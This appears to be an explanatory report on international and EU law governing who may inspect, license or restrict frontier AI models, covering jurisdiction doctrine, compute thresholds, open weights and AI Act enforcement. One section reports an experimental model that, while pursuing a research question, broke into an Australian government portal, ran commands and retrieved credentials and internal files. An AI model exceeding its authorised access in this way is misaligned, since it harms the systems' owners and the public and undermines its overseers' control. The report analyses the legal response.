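# Which Jurisdictions and International Bodies May Inspect, License or Restrict Frontier AI Systems

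## What gives a government authority over a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. General-purpose means that one model can draft contracts, write software, read images and operate a computer for its user. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known frontier systems. Governments want a say over these models because their useful and dangerous abilities are largely the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, points out that a model that writes working code also helps people write malware. It is hard to settle which government should have that say, because the company, its computers and its users are often in different countries, and each country can claim authority based on what is in its territory.

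Developers build a model in stages, starting by gathering and cleaning a vast body of data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, and the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. These strengths are the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower data and feedback. Engineers then add filters, web access and a chat window to make a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate.

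All that spending produces a file that fits on a portable drive. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI index, puts the largest reported models at about a trillion weights. At two bytes each, those weights take up about two terabytes. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

### What governments do, and where they can do it

*Inspecting* a model means demanding information about it, testing it, or entering the premises where a company builds or runs it. California has a mild form of this power. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

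To *license* an activity is to make it unlawful unless an authority has first given permission. For example, the United States has controlled exports of Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip, to China since the chip's launch (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024, *Compute North vs. Compute South*). A seller needs a licence before shipping one there.

To *restrict* a model is to limit, suspend or forbid its training, release, export or use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its new model, Fable 5, within 90 minutes, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, a law-firm article. Anthropic switched off the most powerful version. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I.* (2026).

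All of these measures have to land on some person or object. For a frontier model there are six main places where they can.

| Point of control | What a government can do there |
|---|---|
| The company and its staff | Demand documents, forbid a release, fine the company, prosecute its managers |
| Chips and data centres | Refuse a chip export, enter a building, order the machines off |
| Stored weights | Forbid their transfer, require security, seize copies |
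| The cloud service | Order the operator to keep records or suspend a customer |
| Paying customers | Forbid a purchase or set conditions on use |
| People harmed | Take their complaints, let them sue |

### One model in four places

Suppose a company in San Francisco designs a model called Juniper. It trains the model in a rented data centre in Texas, runs it from another near Dublin, and sells access to businesses in Kenya. A criminal then uses Juniper to break into a Nairobi hospital's records.

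While Juniper is still being designed, the United States and California have nearly all the power over it, because the engineers, offices and bank accounts are all within reach of American courts and police. Other governments may not know that Juniper exists, and they may learn little even after its release. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

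Training takes place in a data center, which is hard to hide, and it usually involves a second company, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Texas and Washington can therefore exercise authority over the chips' owner as well as the developer. A cloud company knows who its biggest customers are and can cut off their access to computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a regulatory scheme in which cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers.

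Two other governments have power further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe the Dutch company ASML as the sole producer of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Taiwan or the Netherlands could slow the training of Juniper's successor by holding back chips or machines, but neither could do much about Juniper itself once the chips are in Texas.

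To serve customers from Dublin, the company must store a copy of the weights there. Irish officials can then enter the building, seize the drives or order the operator to stop, and EU law also applies because Ireland is a member state. Ireland's power over the company is limited, though, because if it closed the site, the company could send its Kenyan traffic through a data centre elsewhere. A threat to the company's sales across the whole European market would put more pressure on it.

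The operator of the Dublin site may well be American, and then Washington has a claim on it as well. A state can claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far this goes. They collected public records on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found American operators behind 48% of the total investment. They then took an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity stands on American soil, and added the American-run share of the rest:

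0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The United States might have a legal claim on roughly three quarters of the world's computing capacity. This estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing power, 36% of that investment had no identifiable operator, Chinese projects are poorly documented, and the data stop in the third quarter of 2024. The order of magnitude still seems believable, and it means that a data centre's location is a poor guide to who has authority over it.

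Kenya has the victims but the least power over Juniper. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the sites of six large cloud companies in October 2023 and found three "regions" (clusters of data centres) in Ireland, two of them with AI chips. Kenya was not among the 39 countries with a region. It does have data centres, some under American operators and some under Chinese ones, but Juniper doesn't run in them. Kenya can forbid its own hospitals, businesses and telephone companies to buy Juniper, or order them to block it. The company behind Juniper would lose some Kenyan revenue, but probably too little to make it change the model.

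### Legal authority, practical power and consent

Lawyers can describe Kenya's difficulty using a standard division of jurisdiction into three kinds, set out by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). *Prescriptive jurisdiction* is a state's authority to apply its law to particular persons or conduct. *Adjudicative jurisdiction* is its authority to bring people or things before its courts and tribunals. *Enforcement jurisdiction* is its authority to compel compliance or punish noncompliance.

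Kenya's parliament could pass a law on AI-assisted hacking that covers foreign developers, since international law lets states regulate some conduct abroad. A Nairobi court could then hear a hospital's claim against a foreign developer and award damages. But Kenya can normally enforce its laws only within its own borders. Kenyan police cannot search an office in San Francisco, and if the developer keeps no money in Kenya, the hospital must ask an American court to enforce the award. Most cross-border disputes about AI involve this gap between where a state's laws apply and where it can enforce them.

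A government can have legal authority without the practical power to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments may claim authority over the same data centre, but whether any of them can compel access or shut off a user depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Even the best-placed government can fall short. American law on chip exports is clear enough, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power.

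Much of what looks like government control is a company's voluntary agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic judged an earlier model, Mythos 5, too dangerous for public release and let only the US government and a few dozen companies test it. Anthropic made that decision itself and could have reversed it. The Commerce Department's order two months later was legally binding, and Anthropic had an hour and a half to comply.

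Some arrangements fall between those two cases. At about the time of the Fable order, the US government set up a "voluntary" review of advanced models before release. According to the lawyers' article in Mondaq, the review rests on the threat of immediate export controls. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would move openly from voluntary to compulsory review. Observer reports that companies would at first choose whether to submit models, and that review would become a condition of selling in the market once it had proved itself. Any such scheme can be tested by asking what happens to a company that refuses. If nothing happens, the government is relying on consent, which can end when a company's management changes or a rival refuses to take part.

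### Counting computation

Several laws use a *compute threshold*, a legal trigger set by the number of operations used in training, because regulators can estimate that number before there is a model to test. They can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one.

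Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the general case for regulating AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Such regulation helps a government see who is building what, steer resources toward safer uses, and enforce prohibitions. Chips are bulky and countable, unlike data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues also warn that this approach becomes less effective over time, because better hardware and software keep lowering the cost of any given ability.

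The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is answering, and less from bigger models. Epoch AI's estimates show how this can weaken thresholds based on training computation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's capabilities index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, took about a fifth as many and scores 145. A threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore cover GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking. Thresholds still work as a simple first filter, but a government that relied on them alone would soon be looking at the wrong models.

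### When anyone can download the weights

The discussion of Juniper so far assumes that its maker keeps the weights and sells only access. Some developers instead publish the weights of their models, which are then called *open-weight*. A user in Nairobi can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K2 Thinking and run it on rented or private machines, without an account and without the developer knowing.

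Governments lose most of their points of control once a developer publishes a model's weights. The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 in an afternoon because one company, Anthropic, controlled access to it. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the same order would have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but left every existing copy running. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) states that nobody can recall or contain such a model after release. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards relatively easily, a problem that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats as a shared international interest. It recommends testing for the worst misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, and developing tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

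Governments keep some control after a model is published. Running a very large model for many users still takes a data centre, which has an owner and a physical location. A government can also punish someone who misuses a copy, if it can find that person. But regulators have the most control before publication, when only the governments where the developer and its computers are located have firm control.

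Closed models avoid this problem only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model had the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a restriction on a closed model's hacking ability will be effective for about half a year before an open-weight model has the same ability.

### Two home governments, and everyone else

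The home government is almost always that of the United States or China. In Epoch AI's data, which run to about the end of 2025, every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Counts of "notable" models for 2025 vary because the database is still growing. Stanford HAI's website lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models, while its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 and 30, with South Korea third at 5. The gap in computing power is wider. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

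The first consequence for other countries is dependence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers full self-sufficiency in AI out of reach for most nations, and notes that access through foreign companies can come with conditions or be lost in a political dispute. Foreign users of Fable 5 faced this for three weeks. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each layer, from minerals to models, and diversifies its suppliers and alliances.

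*How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, an *Economist* article carried by the Hindustan Times, is blunter. It calls a state-backed attempt to catch up with the American frontier doomed, since OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. It advises governments to build data centres at home and keep open-weight models ready as a fallback. However, Richardson and colleagues could confirm domestic operators for only 11% of the investment in their sample, and a government that builds at home but hires a foreign company to run the data centre gains less independence than it may think. Open weights can't be taken back once released, which protects users if Washington or Beijing tries to cut off access but also makes the models very hard for any government to regulate.

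Some governments would rather have a say over the frontier models themselves. In September 2026 the European Commission and the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such testing would mainly affect companies under US or Chinese jurisdiction. The signatories can offer those companies access to a large combined market, or threaten to withdraw it, but they would need the cooperation of the companies or their home governments to enter the laboratories before a release.

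## When does international law let a state regulate AI built or run abroad?

To regulate a foreign model, a government needs a connection to it that other governments will accept. No general treaty lists the accepted connections. They come from *customary international law*, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Lawyers infer these rules from judgments, statutes and diplomatic protests. A law is *extraterritorial* when it applies to people or conduct outside the state that made it. Such laws are common and often lawful, but a state can almost never lawfully send officials abroad to enforce them without the host state's consent.

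### The *Lotus* case

On 2 August 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the ship's officer of the watch, for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the trial. Turkey replied that it could go ahead unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey by its president's casting vote after the judges split evenly.

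The judgment, available on WorldCourts, distinguishes making rules from enforcing them. A state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Within its own territory, however, it has "a wide measure of discretion" to legislate and hold trials about events abroad, subject only to specific prohibitions.

The court also had a narrower reason for its decision. The deaths took place on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory, so Turkey could regard the offence as committed there even though Demons, the careless officer, was on a French ship. France could have tried him as well. Nobody accused Demons of meaning to kill anyone, but the court found no rule that limited Turkey's jurisdiction to intended effects.

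Few lawyers now accept the idea, from the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, that a state may apply its law to anything abroad unless a rule forbids it. The idea came up again in 2002, after a Belgian judge had issued an arrest warrant for the Congo's foreign minister under a law that required no link to Belgium. The International Court of Justice ruled only on the minister's immunity, but several judges wrote separately about jurisdiction. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal called the *Lotus* passage the "high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" (International Court of Justice, *Arrest Warrant (Joint Sep. Op.)*, 2002). The court's president argued in *Separate Opinion of President Guillaume* (2002) that the UN Charter and decolonisation had since strengthened the territorial principle, and pointed out that the 1927 court had never decided whether the general freedom it described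 extended to criminal law. Judge Van den Wyngaert disagreed with him, arguing in her dissent (International Court of Justice, 2002) that trying war crimes committed anywhere was compatible with *Lotus*.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, took the stricter view in its *Restatement (Fourth)*, an influential summary of US foreign relations law. Section 407 requires a "genuine connection" between a state and what it regulates. Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) attributes this requirement, which is contrary to what *Lotus* had suggested, to a change in what states do and believe the law to be.

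The old judgment still has defenders. Serdy (2026), writing for the collision's centenary, argues that critics attack claims the court never made, and that the narrower reason was enough to decide the case. After the judgment, states agreed by treaty that only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute after a collision. But in 2020 an arbitral tribunal used similar reasoning to find that India shared jurisdiction with Italy over the shooting of two Indian fishermen from an Italian ship. Serdy describes the modern rules as a list of situations in which a state has jurisdiction, and does not think that states may regulate whatever they like.

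The dispute matters when no clear rule exists. On the broad reading of *Lotus*, a state could forbid a foreign company's training run unless the company's government could identify a rule against the ban. If a genuine connection is required, the state issuing the ban must show one. Most modern practice supports requiring a connection, and governments writing AI laws generally act as if they need one. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies to foreign developers mainly because they place models on the European market.

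### The accepted connections

| Connection | What the state must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct began or ended on its soil | Ireland regulates a model running in Dublin |
| Effects | Conduct abroad had a substantial effect on its soil | Kenya penalises a foreign developer whose system disables a Nairobi hospital |
| Nationality | The actor is its citizen or company | The United States regulates an American company's training run in the Gulf |
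| Essential state interests | Someone abroad acted against its security or a few comparable interests | France outlaws the use of AI agents abroad to steal its defence secrets |
| Universal jurisdiction | The act is one of a few crimes that concern every state | Any state tries a pirate |

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction, and it covers acts that begin in one country and end in another. If an engineer in California sends a command that damages a server in Canberra, both the United States and Australia can treat the act as happening on their territory.

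The United States may claim jurisdiction over data centres abroad on the basis of nationality. However, a company that Americans set up in Ireland is normally Irish in law, even if Americans own all of it, so the US claim is strongest where the American parent company runs the site itself. The United States tries to get around this limit by applying its export law to chips and software after they leave the country.

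Some states also claim jurisdiction because a victim is their national. Guillaume listed this among the traditional grounds. Higgins and her colleagues noted that this ground, long controversial, now met relatively little opposition, at least for certain offences.

A state may regulate foreign conduct that threatens its essential interests before any damage occurs. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* limits this power to conduct "directed against" the state's security or a limited class of other interests. A foreign intelligence service's use of a model to attack a power grid would qualify. A developer's careless release of a dangerous model probably would not, because the developer is not targeting anyone.

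Judges disagree most about universal jurisdiction. Guillaume recognised only piracy as a true case. Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture require a state that finds a suspect on its territory to prosecute or extradite them, but he saw no basis for charging an absent foreigner over a crime with no link to the prosecuting state. Higgins and her colleagues would allow such charges if the prosecutor is independent, the suspect's own state has had the chance to act first, and the crime is among those the international community considers most heinous. No settled list of such crimes includes reckless AI development, but states could add it by treaty.

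### What competition law adds on effects

Competition lawyers have done the most to develop the *effects principle*, the claim that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. They had a practical reason to do so, because companies can meet in London and raise prices in Chicago.

In *Hartford Fire* (1993), American plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict the liability insurance available in the United States. The US Supreme Court let the claims proceed because the reinsurers had allegedly intended and produced a substantial effect in the country.

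European judges were more cautious. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers outside the European Community had coordinated their prices for European buyers. The European Court of Justice treated the case as one about territory, holding that the producers had *implemented* their agreement inside the common market by selling there. It avoided the word "effects".

In *Intel* (2017), the same court accepted effects as a separate ground for jurisdiction. Intel had made deals with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo over chips for delivery in China. The European Commission saw the deals as part of a plan to keep laptops with a rival's chips off the market everywhere, including Europe. The court held that EU law could apply if the conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union, and that probable effects could be enough to show foreseeability.

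The reasoning in *Wood Pulp* is usually enough to justify regulating a developer that sells access to its model in Europe. European regulators need to rely on *Intel* when the developer sells nothing there, or when the problem comes from a model it has never released. The analogy to cartels is imperfect because a cartel's prices affect buyers directly, whereas the harm from a misused model also depends on the independent choice of the stranger who misuses it. A court could reasonably doubt that such an effect is immediate.

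### Enforcing the rules abroad

The *Lotus* judges wrote that it would "undoubtedly be contrary to international law" for a warship that came upon a collision to send an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. This part of the judgment still holds. According to Opinio Juris, enforcement remains strictly territorial, and section 432 of the *Restatement (Fourth)* restates the rule.

A good reason for wanting evidence does not entitle a state to collect it in another state's territory without consent. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Royal Navy then swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions but also held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

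So a foreign inspector cannot force entry into a Texas data centre, even if the law behind the inspection is sound. The United States can consent to an inspection, by treaty or for a single visit. The developer can hand over its own documents, but only the American government can allow foreign police to exercise official powers on American soil.

Within its own territory, a state can still fine a foreign company, ban its products from the market, or arrest a manager who arrives at the airport. Turkey could try Demons, the French officer in the *Lotus* case, only because his ship sailed on to Istanbul after the collision.

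The rule of *non-intervention* limits this pressure by forbidding a state to coerce another over matters the other may decide freely. Ordinary market regulation is unlikely to breach it. In *Nicaragua* (1986) the International Court of Justice declined to treat even an American trade embargo and cuts in aid as a breach of the customary rule. Criminal trials with no link to the prosecuting state are riskier. Guillaume cites a 1994 German decision that such a trial would violate non-interference. The judges still went ahead with the case because the suspect, a foreigner accused of genocide abroad, had been living in Germany for months.

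A developer's home state, like any state, must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers call this duty *due diligence*. The International Court of Justice recognised it in *Corfu Channel*, which Albania lost because it must have known about the mines in its waters and had warned nobody. If the US government knew that an American company's agents were breaking into foreign government computers and did nothing, the victims would have a complaint against the United States as well as the company. It is uncertain how firmly the duty applies to computers, since a UN group of government experts listed a version of it among its voluntary norms in 2015. Even where it applies, it gives the injured state a claim against the home state but no right to go there and search.

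### The OpenAI model on Australian government websites

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model by setting it research questions, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the model turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

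OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told Services Australia on 10 September through an email address for public tip-offs. The agency's staff noticed the message the next day, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach about two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

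International law gives Australia ample authority to forbid this. The intrusion ended in an Australian government system, so Australia has a connection through both territory and effects, and under *Lotus* it does not matter that OpenAI intended no harm. Australia has already used that authority in section 478.1 of its Criminal Code, which prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that the offence covers conduct abroad. Miralis and Dennis (2025), in *Cybersecurity 2025*, list harm within Australia among the circumstances that allow a prosecution.

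Finding someone to prosecute is harder. The model is not a legal person, so the defendant would have to be OpenAI or one of its staff. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, points out that the prosecution must prove a person intended the unauthorised access. That is difficult when a model acts on its own or outside its instructions. OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed the sites in ways they were not authorised to. This admission helps prove the access but does little to prove anyone's intent.

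In September, Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI would face legal consequences after the hack (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). But by November he was describing the hack as minor, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. According to the same report, the agent broke no current law, though no court has tested that. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

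If the police did investigate, they could examine Services Australia's servers and question anyone in Australia, but they could not search OpenAI's premises in San Francisco or seize records there. Australia and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets police in one member state access data stored in another if whoever has lawful authority over the data agrees. If OpenAI refused, Australia would have to ask the American authorities to obtain the records, or to extradite a suspect.

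OpenAI's reports show why access to its records matters. In a September email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but Australian investigators had no power of their own to check either version against the company's logs. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

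A due diligence claim against the United States looks weak on these facts. OpenAI did not discover the June intrusion until August, and nothing public suggests that American officials knew about it while it was happening. The claim would be stronger if similar intrusions continued and the US government ignored them.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Another proposal would make it an offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, which could mean prosecutors need not prove that someone intended the intrusion. Under a bill planned for 2027, a new regulator would evaluate models and impose penalties, according to The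 Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion.

Australia has a sound legal basis for requiring a report from a foreign developer whose agent has entered an Australian system. It would need a different basis, such as the model's sale to Australians, to test a model before it has affected anything in Australia. Even then, an Australian regulator would need cooperation from OpenAI or the US government to test an OpenAI model that exists only on American servers.

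### Can a risk count as an effect?

Many proposals for AI regulation are meant to work before anyone is hurt. Suppose Brazil ordered a Californian company to stop a training run because the finished model might help someone start a pandemic. The company sells nothing in Brazil and has no staff there, so Brazil's only connection to the training run is that a pandemic might kill Brazilians. No international court has decided whether that risk is enough to give Brazil jurisdiction.

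Brazil's best argument is that courts already act on harm that has not happened. The *Restatement (Third)* covers conduct abroad that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect. In 1990 the Privy Council in London, then Hong Kong's highest court, held that Hong Kong could try people for conspiring abroad to commit a crime there, even if they had done nothing in the territory. The European judges in *Intel* accepted probable effects as enough. If a state could regulate only after a pandemic, its power would be useless, because no fine or trial could repair the loss. The danger also costs Brazil money now if it has to stockpile vaccines and strengthen its hospitals.

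One argument against Brazil is that section 409 of the newer *Restatement*, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page from an open legal casebook, refers only to conduct that "has a substantial effect", but it would be rash to rely much on the shorter wording. The bigger difficulty is that a global catastrophe threatens every country. If exposure to it were enough, nearly 200 governments could each forbid the same training run or set incompatible conditions for it, and the effects principle would in practice become universal jurisdiction. Guillaume warned that letting every state's courts try crimes with no link to that state would risk "total judicial chaos" and favour the powerful. A country with a large market could make its orders effective in California, but Brazil's neighbours could not.

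The precedents for Brazil are also narrower than they look. The Hong Kong conspirators intended to commit a crime, and Intel's deals concerned particular laptops that would otherwise have gone on sale. A training run would lead to a pandemic only through many steps, several of which depend on other people's decisions. Experts differ enormously on the odds, so Brazil could justify almost any order by choosing a high enough estimate.

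A danger common to all states can support jurisdiction. Higgins and her colleagues explained that universal jurisdiction over pirates was lawful because the international community regarded piracy as damaging to the interests of all. This basis required states to recognize the danger together, so a single government cannot create it by declaring an emergency.

On balance, the mere possibility of a future catastrophe is not enough to justify regulating AI built or run abroad, but a specific and foreseeable danger to the regulating state may be. Before June 2026, a developer could have called it speculative that an unreleased model under evaluation in another country would break into a government's computers. The Australian incident makes that much harder to argue. Australia could fairly require foreign developers to contain agents with internet access and to report quickly when containment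 fails, because both duties address a kind of harm it has already suffered. A ban on training the model at all would go well beyond that harm.

A legally safer way for a government to inspect a model before anything goes wrong is to make inspection a condition of selling the model on its territory. This gives the government no power over a developer willing to stay out of its market.

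## What may the European Union demand of developers based elsewhere?

The European Union may demand documents from a foreign developer, test its model, require it to fix or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in all 27 member states. They cover only developers that place a model on the European market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. It did not change the duties of frontier developers or the powers to enforce them.

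Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive authority over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office. A Californian company therefore deals with one European regulator for its models instead of 27 national ones.

### How a sale in Europe triggers the law

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is based, under Article 2 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act calls these companies *providers*. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and the definitions in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* cover free releases as well as paid ones. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download its model's weights is therefore a provider, and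 so is an American company that sells Europeans subscriptions to its model.

In international law this is a territorial claim, as in *Wood Pulp*, so the EU does not need to rely on the more contested effects principle.

Whether a model is placed on the European market depends largely on where its customers are. Juniper, the imaginary Californian model, runs from a data centre near Dublin. If its maker sells access only to businesses in Kenya, that probably does not place Juniper on the European market, though other EU laws still apply at the data centre. Selling a subscription to one business in Lyon would place Juniper on the European market.

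The Act reaches further for complete AI systems than for the models inside them, because it also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the Union. A Kenyan recruitment firm that used Juniper to rank candidates for a French employer could fall under those rules, even if Juniper's maker had no duties in Europe as a model provider.

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office. It must also resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU, but the fines for breaking the rules on models fall on the provider.

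### Basic duties and extra duties

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and from having to appoint a representative, unless the model falls into the Act's top category. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that a provider selling in Europe should respect EU copyright law no matter where it trained the model.

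The top category is the *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The provider may then argue that the model is not dangerous enough to belong in the category.

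The Act partly accounts for capable models that fall below the threshold, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. The Commission can designate such a model after assessing its abilities and reach. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

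Article 55 sets the extra duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must protect the model and the machines that hold it. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's sale, use or "development", a word that matters a great deal in the dispute over laboratory accidents.

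### From an information request to a recall

As the usual first step, *Article 91* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give a reason and a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a company into thinking it may ignore the request, because the Omnibus uses the same term in its new rules for AI systems, where a company does not have to answer a simple request. Article 91 gives model providers no such choice, and the Commission can fine them for not complying.

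If the documents leave compliance in doubt, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows it to test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before either kind of test, the AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then request access through an API, which lets other software query the model, or through other technical means, "including source code". It may appoint outside experts to do the work.

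This power avoids much of the difficulty of enforcing law abroad. Evaluators in Brussels can send questions to a model on a server in Texas, so no European official has to enter the United States. But the evaluators depend on the company to connect them to the right model with the right settings. The article does not mention model weights by name, so a provider could dispute whether it must hand them over.

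Article 92 gives officials no power to enter a building. The Omnibus added one in the new Article 75a, but only for supervising AI *systems* and only at premises in the Union. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company built the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. Its officials could therefore enter such a company's Paris office, copy records and question staff if they were investigating compliance with the rules for systems, such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. They would need a national judge's permission where national law requires it.

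Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict a model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A request to withdraw a model doesn't require such an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". If a company offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding.

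"Request" is a soft word for this power, because a provider that fails to comply with one faces a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A fine could reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales, and €15 million, or 30% of sales, for a start-up with €50 million in sales. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

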